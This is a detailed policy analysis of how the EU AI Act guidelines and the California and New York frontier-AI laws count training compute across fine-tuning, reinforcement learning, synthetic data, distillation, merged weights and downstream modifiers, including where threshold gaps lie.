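California's SB 53 requires the compute total to include "computing for the original training run" and any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. The bill that rewrote New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies this wording. Neither state defines a material modification.

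The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has nearly the same sentence but counts "substantial" modifications. It defines these as significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, that call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing weights involves no training, so the definition does little to settle which operations count.

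| Activity | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Running the teacher during distillation | Not named, but probably counts | Not mentioned |
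| Training a reward model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Training earlier models whose weights the new model reuses | Counts | Probably counts if the new model is a modified version |

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, a developer continues to train a pre-trained model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems. Each token takes as much compute as in pre-training if the developer adjusts all the parameters, but fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model pre-trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, 1% is 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

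Reinforcement learning can use much more computation. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. For each token, writing the attempt takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, for a total of about eight.

Suppose that during reinforcement learning, a model with 100 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 10 million tasks, and each attempt is 5,000 tokens long. The model generates 8 × 10^11 tokens, and the reinforcement learning takes 6.4 × 10^23 operations in total, or 9% of a pre-training run of 7 × 10^24. If the attempts are 50,000 tokens long, it takes 6.4 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as pre-training.

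The 2023 estimate predates reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before answering. It is therefore a poor guide to models from 2025 and 2026, and outsiders can rarely check how those models' developers divide compute between training stages.

Both the EU and the states count reinforcement learning. A model must make attempts to learn this way, so "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers both the attempts and the updates. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that later training can push a model across the threshold even if pre-training did not. For example, a developer that uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning uses 1.01 × 10^26 in total.

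A developer often needs extra models to run this process. A reward model grades attempts, for instance by predicting how people would rate them, and a value function predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. The Commission excludes the compute used to train these models but gives no reason. It may have wanted to spare providers from counting the same reward model's compute again for every model they train with it.

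The exclusion covers training the reward model but not running it. Using it to grade attempts helps improve the main model, so under the general rule that computation probably counts toward the total. In the example with shorter attempts, a reward model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1.6 × 10^22 operations to read every attempt once, which hardly affects the result. A reward model as large as the main one would need 1.6 × 10^23, a quarter as much as the rest of the reinforcement learning.

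### A ledger for synthetic data

Developers use synthetic data when suitable human writing is scarce, or when they want it in a different form, such as a web page rewritten as questions and answers. Suppose a provider spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training. Part of the training data is 5 trillion tokens of text that a model with 400 billion parameters wrote for the purpose. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing the text took

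2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Under the EU guidelines, the total depends on whether the public can access the text.

| Item | Text kept private | Text publicly accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, including training on the text | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Generating the text | 4 × 10^24 | Not counted |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Position relative to the EU threshold | 10% above | 30% below |

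The Commission justifies the exclusion on the grounds that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A provider that downloads billions of web pages cannot know which ones a model wrote, let alone how large that model was. But this reason does not apply to a provider that generated the text itself and kept records. The exclusion depends on whether the data is public, not on who made it, so a provider could apparently lower its compute total by publishing its own synthetic data.

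In the example, the provider would need to publish only a little over a quarter of the text to bring its total below 10^25. Generating that portion cost about $1 million at the price Clark assumed for training compute, which is about what The Future Society estimates compliance costs for a model of this size. The provider could still use the text after publishing it, but its rivals could use it too. A company that already planned to release the data would give up nothing. If a company published data only to avoid the threshold, the Commission could point out that the recital includes synthetic data generation without an exception for public data.

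Compute used to generate private synthetic text counts even if the provider discards most of the text. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest. The provider may exclude the compute for a data-generation experiment that fails if it discards the results. The Commission treats such work as research that improves the model only through what people learn from it.

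It can be hard to tell which of these two rules applies. Suppose the provider generated its 5 trillion tokens in five equal batches and trained on only one. If it made all five the same way and picked the best, the whole 4 × 10^24 counts and the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If the other four were failed trials of different methods, only 8 × 10^23 counts and the total is 7.8 × 10^24. A provider that classifies the batches honestly is at most avoiding the threshold, but one that relabels rejected samples as failed experiments after seeing the total is evading it.

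The ledger also omits the prompt tokens that the generating model reads, each of which also takes about two operations per parameter. If the model rewrites web pages and reads as much as it writes, generation takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total for private text rises to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider can reduce this computation by using a mixture-of-experts model. One with 40 billion active parameters needs only 4 × 10^23 FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens.

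### Does data generation count in California?

Suppose a California developer works at ten times the scale of the ledger, using 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for generating data. Its model is a frontier model only if data generation counts, because that raises the total from 7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26.

The developer would argue that generating text is neither part of the "original training run" nor a modification, because it does not change any model. The legislature named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but left out data generation, although the EU had already named it in the AI Act.

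An official could reply that "shall include" introduces things the total must contain, and that other operations may count too. The definition covers a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and training a model arguably uses the operations that produced its training data. The developer's interpretation seems more natural, but a court could disagree.

An earlier federal proposal would probably have led to the same result. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule proposed under President Biden's order, defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This clearly covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but not writing the data beforehand.

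If California does leave out data generation, the name a developer gives its method could affect the total. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters again makes 16 attempts at each task, generating 8 × 10^11 tokens. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the best attempt at each task. The attempts take 1.6 × 10^23 operations and the fine-tuning takes 3 × 10^22. All 1.9 × 10^23 operations count if this is reinforcement learning, but only the 3 × 10^22 for fine-tuning clearly count if the attempts are data generation. Under the EU guidelines, the label makes no difference as long as the data stays private.

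### Teachers and students

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Suppose a provider trains a 400-billion-parameter teacher on 20 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens of text generated by the teacher.

| Item | Compute | Counts towards the student's EU total? |
|---|---|---|
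| Training the teacher | 4.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Teacher's forward passes to write the text | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes, if the text is private |
| Training the student | 9.6 × 10^22 | Yes |

The student's total is 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU threshold, while the teacher's is almost five times the threshold. If the text is public, the student's total falls to 9.6 × 10^22, just below the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23.

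The Commission does not explain why it excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Counting it would be difficult for the many developers who distil from another company's model and do not know how much compute its training took, but this can't justify the exclusion for a provider that trained the teacher itself. The Commission also does not seem to have objected to counting the same compute more than once, since its general rule suggests that a provider using one private dataset for five students must include the compute used to generate it in all five totals.

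Distillation can also work without the teacher generating any text. The developer runs the teacher on the student's training text to get a probability for every possible next token at each position, then trains the student to match those probabilities. The Commission's rule on synthetic data refers to forward passes that generate data, and a provider could argue that a list of probabilities is not data in that sense.

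The argument is weak because the exclusion applies only to compute used to *train* the parent model, and the Commission's general rule covers everything that contributes to the student's capabilities. The teacher's probabilities determine how the developer adjusts the student's parameters, so the forward passes that produce those probabilities very likely count.

Counting the teacher's forward passes makes a large difference. Running the teacher takes two operations per parameter for each token and training the student takes six, so running the teacher takes more compute if it is more than three times as large as the student. In the example, it takes about 17 times as much. With 12 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, training the student would take 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but the teacher's forward passes would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

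The total also depends on the student's starting weights. Instead of starting from random weights, a provider can make a student by removing parts of the teacher and training what remains to recover the lost ability. The guidelines require a provider that builds a model from existing weights to count the compute used to train them. The student's total would therefore include the teacher's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and be far above the threshold, even if the student performed no better than one trained from scratch. The same rule applies to merged models, so averaging the weights of two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

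The Commission also excludes a parent model's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Taken literally, this would let a provider train a model on its own outputs and then not count the original training. The Commission can't have intended this, because the guidelines require providers to count any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

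### The unreleased teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could use distillation to avoid duties altogether. The company would train an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model below the threshold. They note that whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators check reported compute and whether they look for models that a company uses only internally.

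SB 53 partly prevents this, because training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer. If the company is also large, its framework and its regular summaries of internal risks must cover the teacher. But the company would not have to publish a transparency report for the teacher, which it never deploys, or for the student, which is too small.

EU law is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company could argue that this exception covers a teacher model it uses only to develop student models. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model on grounds other than compute.

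### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models directly. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also counted any model made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model, provided the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

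The Act counted only the cost of the final training run. At Clark's estimate of $69 million for 10^26 operations, before his allowance for failed runs, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The clause would therefore have covered student models trained with only 7% of the compute in the main threshold. At the same price, the teacher model would have needed about 1.45 × 10^26 operations to meet the $100 million cost test.

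The clause still had gaps. It defined distillation as a *supervised* learning technique, so it might not have covered a developer that used the teacher to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". The Act included no test for similarity, so a company could have argued that its student was noticeably worse than the teacher and therefore not covered.

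The original Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would therefore have made a frontier model but owed no duties for it. In practice, the clause would have applied mainly to large companies that distilled their own models.

Cooley confirms that the final amendments removed both the distillation clause and the dollar tests. A student model trained from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations is therefore outside New York's definition, however large its teacher was.

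New York's regulator can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps require a frontier developer to disclose which smaller models it distilled from a frontier model. Extending the definition of a frontier model to distilled models by regulation would be harder to defend, since the legislature deliberately removed the clause that covered them. But from 2028 the regulator must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

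### Remedies for techniques that save training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed remedies for distillation and three other techniques while Executive Order 14110 was still in force and before the Commission published its guidelines.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15% more compute measurably improves general performance | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
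| Distillation and similar reuse of models | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover the student if its teacher is above the threshold, or use a threshold 10 times lower |
| Expanding a trained model | 20% to 76% less training compute | Use a threshold two to five times lower |
| More computation at the time of use | 100 to 1,000 times more per request can replace about 100 times more training | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it |

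Pistillo and Villalobos derived the 15% figure from a published scaling law, in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Error measurements vary by about 1%, so they looked for a fall of 2%, which they could confidently distinguish from noise. A 2% fall requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, and they rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

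They wanted to distinguish disguised retraining from ordinary fine-tuning, which is too common for regulators to track and rarely changes a model's general abilities. But the scaling law describes pre-training, and fine-tuning on well-chosen data may improve a model more with less compute. They acknowledge this in a footnote, quoting an example in which using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute drastically improved performance on some tasks.

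The rule would also create a new way to stay below the threshold. A developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 14% as much for fine-tuning, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26, and none of the fine-tuning would count. California and New York have since chosen to be stricter and count all of the developer's own fine-tuning.

A US export control on model weights also used a percentage, for a different purpose. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the control covered a closed model built on an open-weight one if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the government has since withdrawn the rule that introduced the control.

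The evidence for a tenfold saving from reusing models is mixed. In one set of distillation experiments, the best student models matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Other figures Pistillo and Villalobos cite are larger, but some compare the sizes of the student and teacher models rather than the compute needed to reach the same performance. For example, TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, an early language model.

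They also draw on research on agents that learn by trial and error. In "kickstarting", a student learns from trained teachers but can go on to surpass them. One such agent matched an agent trained from scratch in almost 10 times fewer steps. In "reincarnation", developers reuse earlier agents to train new ones. The savings were 10 to 15 times when the new agent had to match the earlier one, but only 2 to 5 times when it had to surpass it. It is uncertain how far such results apply to large language models.

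The multiplier determines which students a lower threshold would cover. The student with a total of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be above an EU threshold lowered tenfold to 10^24, but below one lowered 2.5-fold to 4 × 10^24. Covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold would need no multiplier, but it would also cover very small and weak students unless legislators added a minimum, as New York first did. The Commission took the opposite approach and excluded the teacher's training from the student's total.

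In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a small trained model to make a larger one, then continues training. The EU guidelines require the provider to count the compute used to train the small model, but this may add very little. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, expansion cut the compute needed by about half, while training the small model took only 1% of the total. Many of the estimates come from models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence for any particular lower threshold.

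Heim's argument that cutting training compute usually weakens a model applies less to distillation and expansion. A developer using either method does perform fewer training operations on the new model, but the model may lose little capability.

### Computation at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's performance by using more compute for each answer. For example, the model can write many answers to a problem and a program can select the best, or the model can work through a problem at length before replying. In one maths test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, ten times as many attempts improved results as much as five times more training compute. In a coding test, using 1,000 times more compute when answering improved results more than a hundredfold increase in training compute would.

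They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can usually replace about 100 times more training compute. Beyond that, performance stops improving on most tasks. Maths and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. These are rough averages from tests that researchers designed for other purposes.

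None of this computation counts towards the EU or state thresholds, because it happens after training and leaves the parameters unchanged. A developer could therefore train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and let it work longer on hard questions. But if the developer saves the answers and trains a model on them, the computation becomes synthetic data generation. The EU then counts it if the data is private, including the computation used to generate answers the developer rejects.

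Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding the extra computation to the training total. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put the efficient amount at about 10^11 operations per request. If the developer used 10^14 instead, a thousand times more, they would treat the model as if it had used 100 times more training compute, or 10^26 FLOP. (Their own example uses 10^15 and calls this an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

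They admit that heavy computation at the time of use may be too expensive to be an attractive way around the law. At Clark's prices, training with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 saves about $94 million. If the extra computation adds one cent to the cost of each answer, the saving is gone after 9.4 billion answers. A company with a popular chatbot could reach this number quickly, but one that sells a few million answers a year to engineers or drug researchers would not.

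The proposal would also make it hard for a developer to tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The computation per request can change after release and may differ between customers. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a simple question and above it when a customer pays for an hour of work on a difficult one. A regulator would have to decide which use represents the model, then convert the computation for that use into training compute at a rate that varies from task to task.

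## Dividing training between runs, models and companies

A developer could also divide the training itself by doing part of it after release, training several models and joining them, or leaving the last stage to another company. Whether this keeps anyone below a threshold depends on which training the law counts toward a single model and which company it holds responsible for the result.

### When stages of training belong to one model

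In its guidelines, the European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, including work others do on the provider's behalf.

Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and six months later uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold after its release and the provider has to notify the Commission, even though each stage was below the threshold on its own.

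Training after a model's release probably counts towards its cumulative compute, even though the AI Act's recital on cumulative compute mentions only activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". The provider will presumably release the improved version too, and the extra training comes before that release. The duty to keep monitoring compute for the rest of the model's life would also make little sense if training after release did not count.

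Spreading a run across data centres doesn't help either. With the hardware method, the provider calculates the operations at each site and adds them up, so three sites that each perform 4 × 10^24 operations count as 1.2 × 10^25. The architecture method uses only the number of parameters and tokens, which don't depend on where the chips are.

The European Commission's first proposal, the working document *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (April 2025), was less strict about stages because it treated some upgrades by the same company as distinct models. For the systemic-risk duties, an upgrade was presumed to be distinct if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The final guidelines dropped the distinction, so a provider can no longer argue that a large enough upgrade is a new model with its own compute count.

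They don't settle how to count versions that branch off from the same base. Suppose a provider pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and makes five specialised versions, using another 10^24 FLOP for each. It seems better to count 7 × 10^24 for each version, because the general rule counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training a version for legal work does nothing for the one that writes code. A literal reading would instead add everything up to 1.1 × 10^25, since all five belong to the same model.

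### Merged and reused weights

If a provider instead trains the parts of a model separately and joins them afterwards, the new model's total includes the compute used to train any merged or reused weights. For example, a provider might train eight expert networks with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, combine them into one mixture-of-experts model and use another 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train them to work together. The total is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, although every individual run was well below the threshold.

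Merging related models can lead to double counting. Suppose two versions share a base that took 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, each received another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training, and the provider averages their weights. Adding the two versions' totals gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting every operation once gives 8 × 10^24. The guidelines don't mention models with a shared base, but the base run happened only once, so the lower figure is easier to defend.

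The rule on merging applies only if the weights end up in one model. A provider could keep two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP separate and write a program that sends each customer's question to whichever is better at that kind of task. The customer would see one product, but each model would be well below the threshold. The Commission says it interprets "model" broadly, so it might object, though little in the text would support the objection. Quality would also suffer, because neither model would have been trained with the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

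### A second company and the one-third rule

A downstream modifier is a company that further trains another provider's model without acting on that provider's behalf. The Commission considers it the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

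Suppose company A trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the weights. Company B, which is unrelated to A, downloads them and trains the model further with 0.28 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 31% of the original compute, so B does not become a provider on the indicative criterion. The modified model used 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP in total, 18% above the threshold, but A's own model is below it. Neither company clearly has to notify the Commission.

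On one reading of the guidelines, which is not settled law, all the compute still counts, because the rule on reused weights would add A's training to the modified model's total. But no company is clearly the provider of the model that crossed the threshold.

The outcome changes with small changes in the facts:

| Who adds training to A's model of 0.9 × 10^25 | Compute added | Total | Who has to notify, on the indicative criterion |
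|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0.28 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^25 | A |
| A contractor acting on A's behalf | 0.28 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^25 | A |
| Independent company B | 0.28 × 10^25 (31%) | 1.18 × 10^25 | Nobody clearly |
| Independent company B | 0.35 × 10^25 (39%) | 1.25 × 10^25 | B |

The gap is fairly narrow. A modification that uses at most one-third of the original model's compute can raise the total to four-thirds of the original, so the total passes 10^25 only if the original model used more than 7.5 × 10^24. The total cannot exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 unless a third company modifies the model again. If each new modifier could treat the previous version as its "original", eight successive modifications would raise the total almost tenfold without anyone exceeding one-third. That would take eight independent companies, each using more compute than the one before.

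B may also leave some of its compute out of the comparison. When the original model has no systemic risk, the guidelines appear to count only compute that directly updates parameters towards the one-third threshold. B could then use a further 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and its counted compute would still be 31% of the original model's, although the modified model's cumulative total would be 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP.

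To apply the one-third rule, B has to know how much compute A used. If A has not told B and B cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. In the example, B's limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and its modification would be 84 times that limit. B would be a provider, though it might not know that the total had crossed 10^25 FLOP. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask the original developer for its compute figure or to estimate it themselves.

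A modest error in that estimate can change whether B counts as a provider. If A's model actually took 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, B's modification used 35% of that amount, which makes B a provider. The guidelines accept errors of up to 30% in compute estimates, a much wider margin than the difference between the two figures for A's model.

### The test that the Commission dropped

The April working document would have covered the example. It proposed that a modifier should take on the systemic-risk duties if the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure. The European Commission explained that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model for systemic risk, since the original was too small to need an assessment. The final guidelines' section on modifiers has no such test, although the same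 reasoning applies equally there.

The law firm Orrick compared the two versions in *EU Commission* (2025) and notes that the Commission's position changed on several points. The guidelines do not explain why the Commission dropped this test, but it would have been harsh on companies that made small modifications. If training the original model had used 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that added 2 × 10^22, or 0.2%, would have had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the entire model.

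The Commission says it made the threshold relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one, so the same modification could fall above or below a fixed threshold depending on the model's size. The drawback is that the permitted modification grows with the original model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is 1.27 × 10^25. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider under the indicative criterion, although a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to carry systemic risk. The working document would have set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

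### How the Commission could still hold someone responsible

The Commission could most easily answer the example by pointing out that one-third is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification made a significant difference, and under the guidelines each case needs its own assessment. If B's training made the model much better at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, the Commission could treat B as the provider even at 31%.

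In reply, B could quote the *General FAQ* on the European Commission's website, which states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and specifies these as modifications above the one-third threshold. B could not rely on this completely, because the same page repeats that a case-by-case assessment is always necessary, but it would help B argue that it had acted in good faith.

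If A and B planned the division together, the Commission could instead argue that B acted on A's behalf. All the training would then count toward A's model, and A would have to notify. The contract would matter, as would who paid for the second stage and who received the finished weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and gives the example of fine-tuning through an API (an interface to a model that stays on its provider's computers). The customer never holds the weights, so the original provider may count as the modifier. A company that downloads open weights controls its own copy, so it looks much more like an independent modifier.

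The Commission could also designate the modified model as one with systemic risk, regardless of its compute. It would still have to decide which company was the provider.

### California counts the model's compute but looks for one developer

SB 53 has no one-third rule. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the compute total includes the original run and any compute "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In the same example at ten times the scale, A uses 9 × 10^25 operations and B uses 2.8 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, the modified model used 1.18 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model.

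However, the duties apply to frontier developers, and a person qualifies only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A has used 9 × 10^25 operations and B has used 2.8 × 10^25, so neither passes it alone. The model could therefore count as a frontier model under California law even though neither company is a frontier developer. An official might argue that A's compute counts as B's when B builds on A's model, because the threshold includes the original run, but this is hard to reconcile with the words "the person has used".

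On the narrower reading, California's gap is much wider than the EU's. A and B could each use 9.9 × 10^25 operations and produce a model trained with nearly 2 × 10^26. In the EU, B would have become a provider long before that. But the gap is little help to a company that is already a frontier developer because of an earlier model. It must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model, and the law does not say that the company must have done all the training itself.

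The law's $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A group with $3 billion in revenue therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that earns $20 million.

There is no matching rule for compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and gives it to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. Under a literal reading, neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so the revenue test never applies. Japanese groups used a similar division to keep a VAT benefit. This would be risky in California, because a parent company that planned both stages arguably started the training itself and intended to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A regulator would need to see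 the group's internal plans to prove that intent.

### SB 1047's separate line for fine-tuned models

The year before, California's legislature had dealt with second companies in more detail in SB 1047, which had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53. Under the text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a company that fine-tuned a "covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The original model would have been covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

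An earlier draft of SB 1047 set the threshold for modifications relative to the original model's training compute, as the EU now does. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi's newsletter post on the bill's amendments, the draft required developers who let others fine-tune their models to provide the information needed to tell whether a modification had crossed the threshold. The post summarises this as telling modifiers the original compute "so we can divide by four". A fixed threshold made this disclosure unnecessary, because modifiers only had to count their own operations.

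The fixed threshold would not have applied to the example with A and B. B's 2.8 × 10^25 operations are just below it, and the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered, which A's model was not. Even if B had used 5 × 10^25 operations, the state would have had to argue that the combined model counted as newly trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The bill's June 2024 version left no gap for copies of covered models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a copy fine-tuned with less than the threshold remained a "derivative" of the original model. The original developer had to consider the risk from such derivatives before release. The legislature later added the $10 million condition to both categories, new covered models and fine-tuned derivatives. Read literally, the bill then placed a copy that cost less than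 $10 million to fine-tune in neither category. At Clark's price for compute, that would have excluded any fine-tuning that used less than about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. This was probably a drafting mistake, and the governor's veto meant nobody had to resolve it.

The bill's definition of a "person" included joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned a run together could have counted as one developer with one compute total. SB 53's definitions don't include "person".

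SB 1047 also directed courts to disregard the formal separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability and the state could not otherwise recover penalties or damages. The clause determined who would pay and did not add one affiliate's compute to another's.

### Consortia and contract training

Under the EU guidelines, a company that commissions a model and places it on the market is the provider, even if a contractor did all the training. If company A pays company B to train a model using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and A then sells the model in Europe, A has to notify the Commission. A would still have to do so if it split the training between two contractors using 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, because both work on A's behalf.

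For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. All the compute counts toward the model, whichever member supplies it, so ten members that each contribute 2 × 10^24 FLOP to one training run produce a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The members may well disagree about which of them must file the notification, and the guidelines leave this to a case-by-case assessment.

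A developer outside the EU can pass the duties on to a customer. If the developer clearly excludes the distribution and use of its model in the EU, but a customer builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider. A small software company could therefore become responsible for a model above 10^25 FLOP that it did not train and whose records it has never seen.

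SB 53 does not mention contract training. A contractor that performs more than 10^26 operations for a client has clearly trained a frontier model. The client may also be a frontier developer if paying for and directing a run counts as "using" the computing power, which seems reasonable but is not certain. The client normally releases the model, and handing it the weights may not count as deployment by the contractor, since the law excludes transfers whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. In that case, if the client is not a frontier developer, nobody would owe a transparency report when the model reaches the public.

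### Ordinary practice and speculation

Companies often fine-tune other developers' open-weight models, usually with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Modifications as large as the one in the example seem to be rare. The working document of April 2025 assumed that few or no modifications reached its proposed limits, and the final guidelines say that perhaps few now use more than one-third of the original compute. Both predict that the number will grow as companies spend more on modification.

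Consortia have trained general-purpose models too. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM in 2022, but training it took about 4 × 10^23 operations, far below the systemic-risk threshold.

The arrangements designed to avoid a threshold are speculative. None of the legal texts and commentaries discussed here reports a company that gave the last part of a run to a partner, divided a run between subsidiaries or passed a model along a chain of modifiers to stay below a threshold. This is weak evidence that no company has done so, because a private contract between two companies would leave little public trace.

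A planned division would also save little money in the EU. In the notch model, a developer that wants to use 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP loses only about $160,000 by stopping at the threshold, at Clark's price for a run of that size. The loss rises to about $520,000 at 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, the most that a single modifier can reach under the one-third rule without generating its own data. To avoid that loss, the developer would have to hand a nearly finished model to a company it does not control. A developer that already planned to publish its weights would lose the least from this, and it needs no secret agreement because any company can download the model and continue the training.

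## Whether developers have kept training runs below the thresholds

No public evidence shows that a developer has deliberately kept a training run below a reporting threshold. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, and few models are close enough to a threshold to be useful evidence. The most relevant statement is Anthropic's, which says that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms could explain that even if the company never considered the law.

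### Counting the models

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a database of notable AI models with estimates of their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch's figures that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. By 2026, Crowell & Moring put the number above 10^26 at "a handful".

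Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute used for AI. Training compute in Epoch's database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while an analysis of chip supply and spending suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which gave a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and to running models for customers. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

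"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148.

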